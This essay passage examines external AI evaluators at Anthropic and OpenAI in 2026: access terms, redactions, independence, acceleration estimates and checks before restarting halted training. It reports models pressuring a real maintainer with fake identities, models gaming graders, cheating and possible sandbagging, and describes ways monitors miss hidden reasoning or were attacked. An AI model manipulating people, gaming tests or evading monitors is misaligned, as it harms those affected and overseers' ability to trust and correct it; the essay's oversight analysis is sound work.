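At the end of September, six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies accepted four layers of oversight: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give them legal force.

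The audit commitment requires only that a company work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, so a six-week study of a few models would arguably count. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thought in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfied the Accord but fell short of Altman's earlier pledge. He was still glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors.

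### Two companies' terms

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. The arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio as an evaluator and mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face.

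OpenAI began with a set of principles. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September, it wanted outsiders to examine whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether teams follow the conditions in them, and whether training rewards deception. On 16 November it named four assessors for a first phase:

- Apollo Research investigates whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
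- Goodfire analyses models' internal activity to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce reviews the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

The table combines the companies' announcements with details from the assessors and press reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in particular detail.

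| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR can use internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Each assessor gets what its task needs, such as selected models, training checkpoints or monitoring records |
| Staffing | Six METR employees; Faculty leads Accenture's work | Six people from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee |
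| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Payment | METR gets equipment and workspace; Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace |
| Choice of questions | METR assesses risk; Accenture tests models, their alignment and their safeguards | Apollo tests four agreed claims; METR sets its own priorities within one agreed RL run; Transluce reviews selected tests |
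| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not, in Apollo's case, merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo plans two reports; Transluce can publish results only about released models |
| Employee interviews | Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to staff | Apollo can speak to pre-approved staff, and needs an attestation or its own evidence to publish what they say |
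| Disputes | Anthropic decides disputes over what counts as sensitive | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a board committee |
| Conflicts of interest and cooling-off | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally | OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

METR seems to have the most freedom of the four assessors at OpenAI. Within the chosen run, it can decide what to look for and change its searches as it learns more. Goodfire is closer to a contractor, as Mowshowitz observed, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an outside assessment of them.

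Critics mostly objected that OpenAI's assessors see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that their access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself said it did not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

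The lack of Slack access matters for restart decisions because reading ordinary staff conversations is one of the few ways to find a warning that nobody has put in an incident file. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July, the people in charge did not know that another team had already seen signs of the agents' message board.

### Apollo's four claims and two reports

Apollo's pilot is the closest of these arrangements to a test of a safety case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or controls that are supposed to keep it, or its successors, in line. The team will assess four claims:

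1. Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke it.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The claim about training incentives is relevant to what went wrong before a halt. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, the relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and conversations with researchers. Apollo can use these to look for tasks in which a model got more reward by getting around its controls. Its earlier work with OpenAI found that, as RL proceeds, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. But finding no such tasks would not be enough to justify a restart. In the September case, by OpenAI's account,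 the model engaged in the behaviour that led to the halt even though training had correctly penalised it.

If red-teaming provokes no subversion, the model may simply have recognised the attempts as tests.

The remaining two claims depend on each other. Suppose a model made ten attempts at subversion during internal use, and OpenAI's monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so a clean record would be good evidence that there had not been ten attempts. But if the monitors relied on the model's written reasoning, and the model left out the same kind of thought every time, they could miss all ten. A clean record is therefore weak evidence until someone has established that subversive reasoning would show up in the written reasoning.

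Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. If OpenAI had to decide whether to restart training after the first report but before the second, it would have outside evidence about a possible cause but none about whether its monitors could catch a recurrence.

By early December, the scope was in dispute. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was limiting the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already described the terms as too weak to meet its standard for embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. If Meinke is right, the claim about internal use is the hardest to support, because records from one part of one model's training can't establish how OpenAI's models behave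 when its staff use them.

### What employees can tell an assessor

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning the company confirms it as an official statement, or if Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, as Mowshowitz recounts from Apollo's announcement.

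After a halt, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for two days while the model ran thousands of tasks. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or the logs showed a two-day gap. Otherwise, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to its monitoring. They would know to trust the report less, but they wouldn't know that two days of evidence were missing.

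There is a reasonable case for such a rule. An engineer may misremember dates or not know that a second monitor was running. A formal attestation is also harder to dismiss later than an anonymous remark, because the company has to stand behind it. But interviews are useful partly because employees know things that are not in the logs, and the rule works worst for this evidence because a company has least reason to confirm anything that would delay a restart.

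Another problem is that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so the employee could not warn an assessor quietly. Von Arx said employees help assessors see what they're missing. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

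Employees may also think about October, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni two days after signing the Accord. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), notes that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

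All three dispute this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond what their jobs required. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors, who work with AI whistleblowers, side with the researchers and point out that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence.

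Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and companies need to control confidential information. But an employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a faulty monitor now has to judge how much they are allowed to say, knowing that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over that limit. OpenAI would give up very little by promising in writing that employees may answer any question from an approved assessor without penalty.

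### Redactions in practice

In November, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

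METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which made their own terms confidential, readers might not have known how much was missing.

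Still, nobody outside the two organisations can check how METR reasoned from the redacted evidence. That is a serious loss because METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement to choose among them, much as they would otherwise have relied on Anthropic's.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic can redact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported in October that Anthropic could require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but METR's November report describes a right to redact any non-public information in the post. The two accounts may refer to different agreements. In either case, Anthropic applies the rule itself. A neutral person with access to the full report could check that each redaction fits a category.

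OpenAI will let Transluce's staff examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but Transluce's contract bars them from publishing results about such models. This is the restriction that matters most after a halt, because a frontier model halted during training is nearly always internal. Transluce could therefore find that a retrained model still deceives its graders and be unable to tell the public until OpenAI released the model.

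Transluce's full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns directly to that committee if executives don't resolve them. This channel is useful because it reaches people with authority over the company without passing through the managers who want to restart training. But the public wouldn't see the warning or the committee's response.

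### Payment and other ties

Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture doesn't clearly meet that standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes it as a firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. A report that Claude was too dangerous to keep training would hurt a product that Accenture helps clients adopt. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, so it may meet a strict reading of the criterion, but it could still have a conflict of interest.

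Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI as an advantage. It says embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

The planned spending would total $400 million a year if each company invests $1 billion over five years. At the $150 an hour used earlier for a researcher, or about $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year, that would pay for more than 1,300 researchers if it were all spent on them. METR has six people at Anthropic. The money is meant to build capacity across the field, so probably only part of it will go towards examining Anthropic, but it could still mean that the larger evaluator is the one with closer commercial ties.

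METR discloses, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and would probably have to withdraw under the rules that apply to accountants. Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and rules that strict could exclude many of them because they have worked or studied with people at the labs. For now, disclosure and a mix of assessors with different ties are more realistic than a completely separate profession.

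OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer every outside assessor payment that did not depend on the results, and some assessors declined it. This policy removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. Transluce avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from OpenAI, but it uses computing that OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI could make its work harder by supplying less.

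Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed, to discourage assessors from softening a report in the hope of a job. OpenAI lists them in its protocols, along with conflict-of-interest disclosures. A rule for individual staff would not cover an offer to buy the whole organisation, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

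Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. US national banks largely fund their federal examiners through compulsory fees, so payment by the company under review doesn't by itself disqualify an evaluator. But a bank can't choose a different examiner or end the examination. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

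### The contracts against written standards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots, with fixed terms and an agreed scope, belong near the bottom. METR's ongoing presence at Anthropic is closer to continuous assessment. But a long stay alone wouldn't raise it to the highest level, because a company that controls access and decides what counts as sensitive could still mislead an auditor.

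The European Union's Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. They must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, for example at least 20 business days. The developer must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. If a restart contract included that last clause, the developer could not turn a hidden test into training material after one use.

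The Code's main checkpoint is the release of a model on the European market, and a company could restart an RL run well before then. The time allowance of 20 business days, or four weeks, is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, which lasted two weeks in August and 11 days in September.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare how much each could see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She added that assessors who test only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A restart test should therefore include the tools the model will have when training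 resumes.

### Testing the evidence before training resumes

METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to what a restart would need. METR can sample versions of a model from within an RL run, read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged, and choose its own experiments. If those terms applied to a halted run, METR could compare the model before and after the repair and look for failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The terms currently cover one selected run, and a later halt might involve a different run.

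Transluce's terms add safety-case documentation and the right to use some of its own tools and tests, which would make it less reliant on OpenAI's graders. With the documentation, Transluce could also ask which models produced or graded the evidence. But OpenAI decides whether to grant any additional access. Transluce can report a refusal publicly, which puts some pressure on OpenAI, but the report might not come out until after training has restarted.

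If assessors begin when training stops, six weeks or four months is too long for pauses like those of 2026. A team already working in the building could begin within days, which is a strong practical argument for permanent evaluators. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had created a 14-day interval before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, which may be a suitable time for evaluators to work. METR's six people could run some checks in two weeks, but probably couldn't investigate thoroughly.

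Under the announced terms, no assessor gets a vote on whether training resumes. METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, and Transluce can warn OpenAI's board committee, but neither can require a company to wait. Gyges argues that any authority METR has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it could let training restart before anyone outside had read the criticism.

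Companies have some reason not to give outside assessors a veto. An assessor with a narrow brief might block useful safety work along with the dangerous run, and it would not bear the consequences of a mistaken delay. A contract could still give assessors a fixed period to examine both the halted and the repaired model, and require the board committee to answer their report in writing before training resumes. If that period were the Code's 20 business days, counted from the day after the halt, OpenAI's September pause would have lasted until at least 16 October instead of 1 October.

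## Outside checks of a lab's own findings

An outside team with four weeks before a restart could spend them reading the developer's safety case, redoing its calculations, rerunning its tests or writing new ones. In 2026 METR read Anthropic's risk reports and reanalysed some of the company's data to assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR thought the company's August report had understated the speedup.

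### A figure just under the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

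In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also had access to the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. Using the private figures, METR got 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

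The public sentence was literally true of that indicator. But a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and readers of the public version couldn't know how close the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

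A developer could report on a restart condition in the same way. If it had to keep escapes below 1% of runs, it could accurately report "below 1%" whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.99%, and only someone with the underlying figure could tell which.

### How METR made its own estimate

METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, making its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic also supplied training metrics, computing figures, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models, though it could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer, so METR worked entirely from the company's records and its employees' answers.

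The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score.

acceleration = yearly rise in AECI since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before then

METR's main result was an acceleration of 1.9, which would mean, for example, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. The estimate varies a good deal with the method.

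| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The alternative analyses mostly fitted the data about as well as the main one. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

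Access to unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. He thought someone looking only at released models could still have argued that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

The overall judgement of about 2 also drew on evidence that METR saw but Anthropic would not let it publish, and the team was not unanimous. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work. Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own jobs, but METR treated this as very loose evidence, and engineers can prepare experiments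 faster without learning anything useful from them.

#### Two ratios

METR and Anthropic measured slightly different things. Anthropic's August statement, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), was about how much faster research was going than it would have without AI. METR's November figure compares current progress with past progress, when factors besides AI were also different. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

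METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the increase is 1.0 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI, progress would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. AI's own multiplier is then

2.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

So even METR's November estimates are roughly compatible with Anthropic's August sentence, if research speed and benchmark progress rise together. Those estimates also put total acceleration at about the threshold. The stronger criticism of Anthropic is that it told METR, but not the public, that acceleration might be over 2.

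### Anthropic's response and the check that never happened

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A critic would need this evidence to dispute METR's view that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

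While the assessment was under way, and before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. This division is one of three measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report publicly, and the company planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. For now the public has Anthropic's own numbers, though METR did disclose that the check is missing. In a restart, the decision-maker should receive a list of every check the developer cancelled, with the reason for each.

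METR made two other disclosures that bear on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's report may have prompted the change, but the timing doesn't establish that.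 Anthropic's incentives are also unclear, since fast progress might appeal to investors and alarm regulators.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

METR had no models to experiment on, but in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let each other experiment on theirs. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models through the normal developer interface, and both published their findings on 27 August. They relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the finished products. Relaxing safeguards is reasonable when testing for a restart too, since a model in training usually runs without a product's filters.

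Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and its own for flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Overall, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, often giving detailed help when simulated users asked for something plainly harmful, including plans for terrorist attacks. Every model tested except o3 showed some excessive agreement with users.

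OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual accuracy and scheming. The Claude models followed the higher-priority instruction well when two conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers. The tester chooses how to count refusals, and that choice determines whether Claude looks safer or merely less useful here. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests when it reasoned before acting.

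The developers may already have known some of this, because companies don't publish everything their tests find. But the finding about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came from tests that OpenAI had not designed, and it concerned models that millions of people were already using.

A competitor has the expertise, the computing power and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But when two companies assess each other, both might soften their criticism. Tests that a company developed on its own models also may not suit another's. Anthropic's tests had grown out of problems it had seen in Claude, so they could miss faults peculiar to GPT models. Both companies warned against reading the results as an exact comparison.

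### Checks by government institutes

Government testers don't compete with the developers, and their findings can be uncomfortable. Bot Mutiny reports that in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real maintainer of a GitHub project into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

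Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5, and one of its main claims is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Someone reviewing that claim from the report alone would learn of such an incident only if Anthropic had included it. AISI got its evidence by giving the model a task. The case also shows a drawback of outside testing, because the maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part. An institute that tests a halted model needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

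In an earlier check in 2025, by OpenAI's account, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The product's other protections seemed to make the vulnerabilities useless, but the testers combined them with a prompt that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. A reviewer who checked the safeguards one at a time could easily have approved them all. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

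### What each kind of check can catch

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation examines whether the developer did its own assessment properly. It includes replication testing, review of the methods, and holistic review, which follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. Robustness assessments use methods the assessor chooses, including adversarial attacks. Supplementation lends the developer expertise or extra staff.

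These categories overlap with the four strengths of check but don't match them exactly.

| Check | Closest Forum type | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's report | Methodology and holistic review | Gaps in the argument, unsuitable tests, conclusions that go too far | False or missing data, faulty test software |
| Reanalysing its data | Confirmation, though the Forum has no separate category for it | Arithmetic mistakes, selective summaries, results that depend on one choice of method | Errors made when the developer collected the data |
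| Rerunning its tests | Replication testing | Lucky results, mistakes in running or scoring the test | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Designing new tests | Open-ended assessment and adversarial testing | Failures the developer never looked for | Whether the developer's own figures are right |

The table has no row for supplementation because it isn't a check. If a biologist designs a test for a developer's internal team, the evidence improves but is still the developer's, so somebody else has to examine it.

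#### Reading and reanalysis

An outside reviewer can find problems in a lab's report just by reading it. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it.

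A reviewer of a restart case should also say separately whether it agrees with the lab's conclusion and how much the lab's evidence supports it. If METR had reported only that it agreed with Anthropic, nobody would have known that the survey contributed little. That wouldn't have mattered much for a model that had already been in use for months, but a reviewer of a halted model has no such record to rely on.

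The lightest review in this series, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the text. A study like this can find a weak inference about monitoring but can't establish whether the monitor was running.

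To calculate 1.97, METR went a step beyond the developer's wording and examined its numbers. This kind of check takes little effort and works best when the developer has to hand over all of its results. A company that ran a test five times and supplied only the best three results could mislead even a very careful analyst.

#### Rerunning a test

The Forum recommends focusing replication on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. By that standard, the August acceleration figure was an obvious candidate. A proper rerun would have required the unreleased models, nearly identical versions of the older ones, and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to get all this, which helps explain why plain reruns are rarer than reviews or new tests.

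Reruns also need more trials than people may expect. Suppose a developer reports that a repaired model broke its restrictions in 2 of 200 runs, or 1%. An outside team repeats the test and counts 7 in 200, or 3.5%. This looks like a serious contradiction. But if the true rate were the same both times, each of the nine failures would be equally likely to fall in either set, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time:

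2 × (1 + 9 + 36) ÷ 2⁹ = 92 ÷ 512 ≈ 0.18.

With 1,000 runs each and the same rates, the counts would be 10 and 35, a difference that chance would produce about once in 4,000 tries. An outside team that can do only 200 runs will often be unable to tell whether it has replicated or refuted the developer's result. It would do better to agree beforehand on how large a difference would block the restart.

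#### New tests

New tests give the best chance of finding an unexpected danger. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but that models near or past one might need robustness testing too. A halted model is nearly always near or past a threshold, so reading the lab's findings and rerunning its tests would be weak grounds for resuming training without further testing.

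In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research attacked the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI, as it existed on and before 21 July, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but that METR had not verified this. The company's restarts that summer and autumn relied heavily on monitoring. If a new test finds a fault, the case for restarting should include a retest by the people who found it, because otherwise the only evidence that the fault is fixed would be the developer's assurance.

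The Forum allows people inside the company to do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team whose work they examine. It classifies assessments by how the assessor works, without considering whose data or AI tools the assessor uses, though these can remove much of the assessor's independence.

### How outsiders inherit the developer's mistakes

METR's acceleration estimate depended on Anthropic's benchmark scores. Suppose, in the earlier example, that 3 of the 19 points gained in the latest year came from a better testing set-up that Anthropic had not used on older models. The true acceleration would then be 1.6, but METR could fit the data in a dozen ways and still get about 1.9, because every fit would use the same scores. To find the mistake, someone would have to test an old model and a new one under the same conditions.

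Test software can carry an error just as easily. If the developer's scoring program records a run that timed out as safe, an outside team that borrows the program will make the same mistake. Even groups with no other connection can share an error this way. AISI's open-source testing framework, Inspect, has many outside users, and a fault in it could affect all of their results. An outside team should write its own scorer for at least a sample of runs, then look at the cases where the two scorers disagree.

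#### Whose AI METR used

METR used AI, almost certainly Claude, for the November assessment. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis. So METR appears to have used Anthropic's model to analyse how much Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's research.

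METR says on its website that the companies it works with have provided tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. In a personal note in July, METR's Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's public figures on merged code to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa (2026) warned that colleagues disagreed and that the maths had been "checked by Claude but not a second human". Every calculation in a restart case should likewise state whether a person or a model checked it.

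The danger depends on what Claude did. If it wrote code to fit a trend line, a person can read the code or repeat the fit in a spreadsheet. An omission would be much harder to notice if Claude summarised interviews or suggested which odd results deserved a closer look. There is no sign that Claude distorted METR's analysis, but a halted model would be under suspicion in a way that Claude was not in this assessment.

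METR has relied on AI for more delicate work, using it in 2025 to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review turned up many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. As with OpenAI's red-teaming models, people can check the problems the AI reviewer found more easily than they can rule out ones it missed. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also raised METR's confidence, so METR was relying on the company's word as well.

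Anthropic's August risk report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". It is in the part on whether Anthropic's models might be dangerously misaligned, which Jurkovic and colleagues also reviewed. Criticism from Claude could be valuable, since people can judge it on its merits. Its approval should count for very little, because a misaligned Claude would have strong reason to approve.

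An assessor can't easily avoid the developer's AI by switching to a competitor's model, because that could mean sending the competitor confidential data. Anthropic, for example, would be unlikely to let METR send its training data to OpenAI's servers. The assessor could avoid both companies by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Such models are some months behind the best ones, which should matter little for fitting trend lines but more for reading thousands of pages of an agent's reasoning. For that reading, the assessor could have the developer's stronger model search for problems, then have the open-weight model and a person each read a random sample of the transcripts in which the developer's model found none.

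## Review by people without AI help

An assessor who reads a random sample of transcripts without AI help is doing human-only review on a small scale. "Human-only review" can mean at least three rules, and an agreement about restarts would have to say which one applies.

In *unaided review*, reviewers may not use AI at all, even to summarise a report, explain code or choose which transcripts to read. They can still use ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or a program that searches logs for an address. This keeps every model out of the reviewers' judgement, though the halted model may still have written the material they read.

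*Unrelated-AI review* lets reviewers use any AI except the halted model and its relatives. The agreement would have to define "relative", and the definition should at least cover other versions of the same model and any model trained on its output. The rule avoids the preference that AI judges show for answers from their own model family, but reviewers can still pick up the mistakes of whichever model they use instead.

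*Signed review* allows any AI help, even from the halted model, as long as a named person understands the claim and takes responsibility for it. The only thing it forbids is approving a claim because a model rated it correct. This rule is the easiest to follow and also the easiest to fake.

Developers who have never used AI in code review are already rare. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1% of the developers surveyed had no experience of it, while 79% had used AI to understand a code change or guide their review. A quarter had used it to decide which changes to concentrate on. That last use is the most worrying after a halt, because a model that directs reviewers' attention can steer them away from a problem without telling them anything false.

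### The STOC 2027 rules

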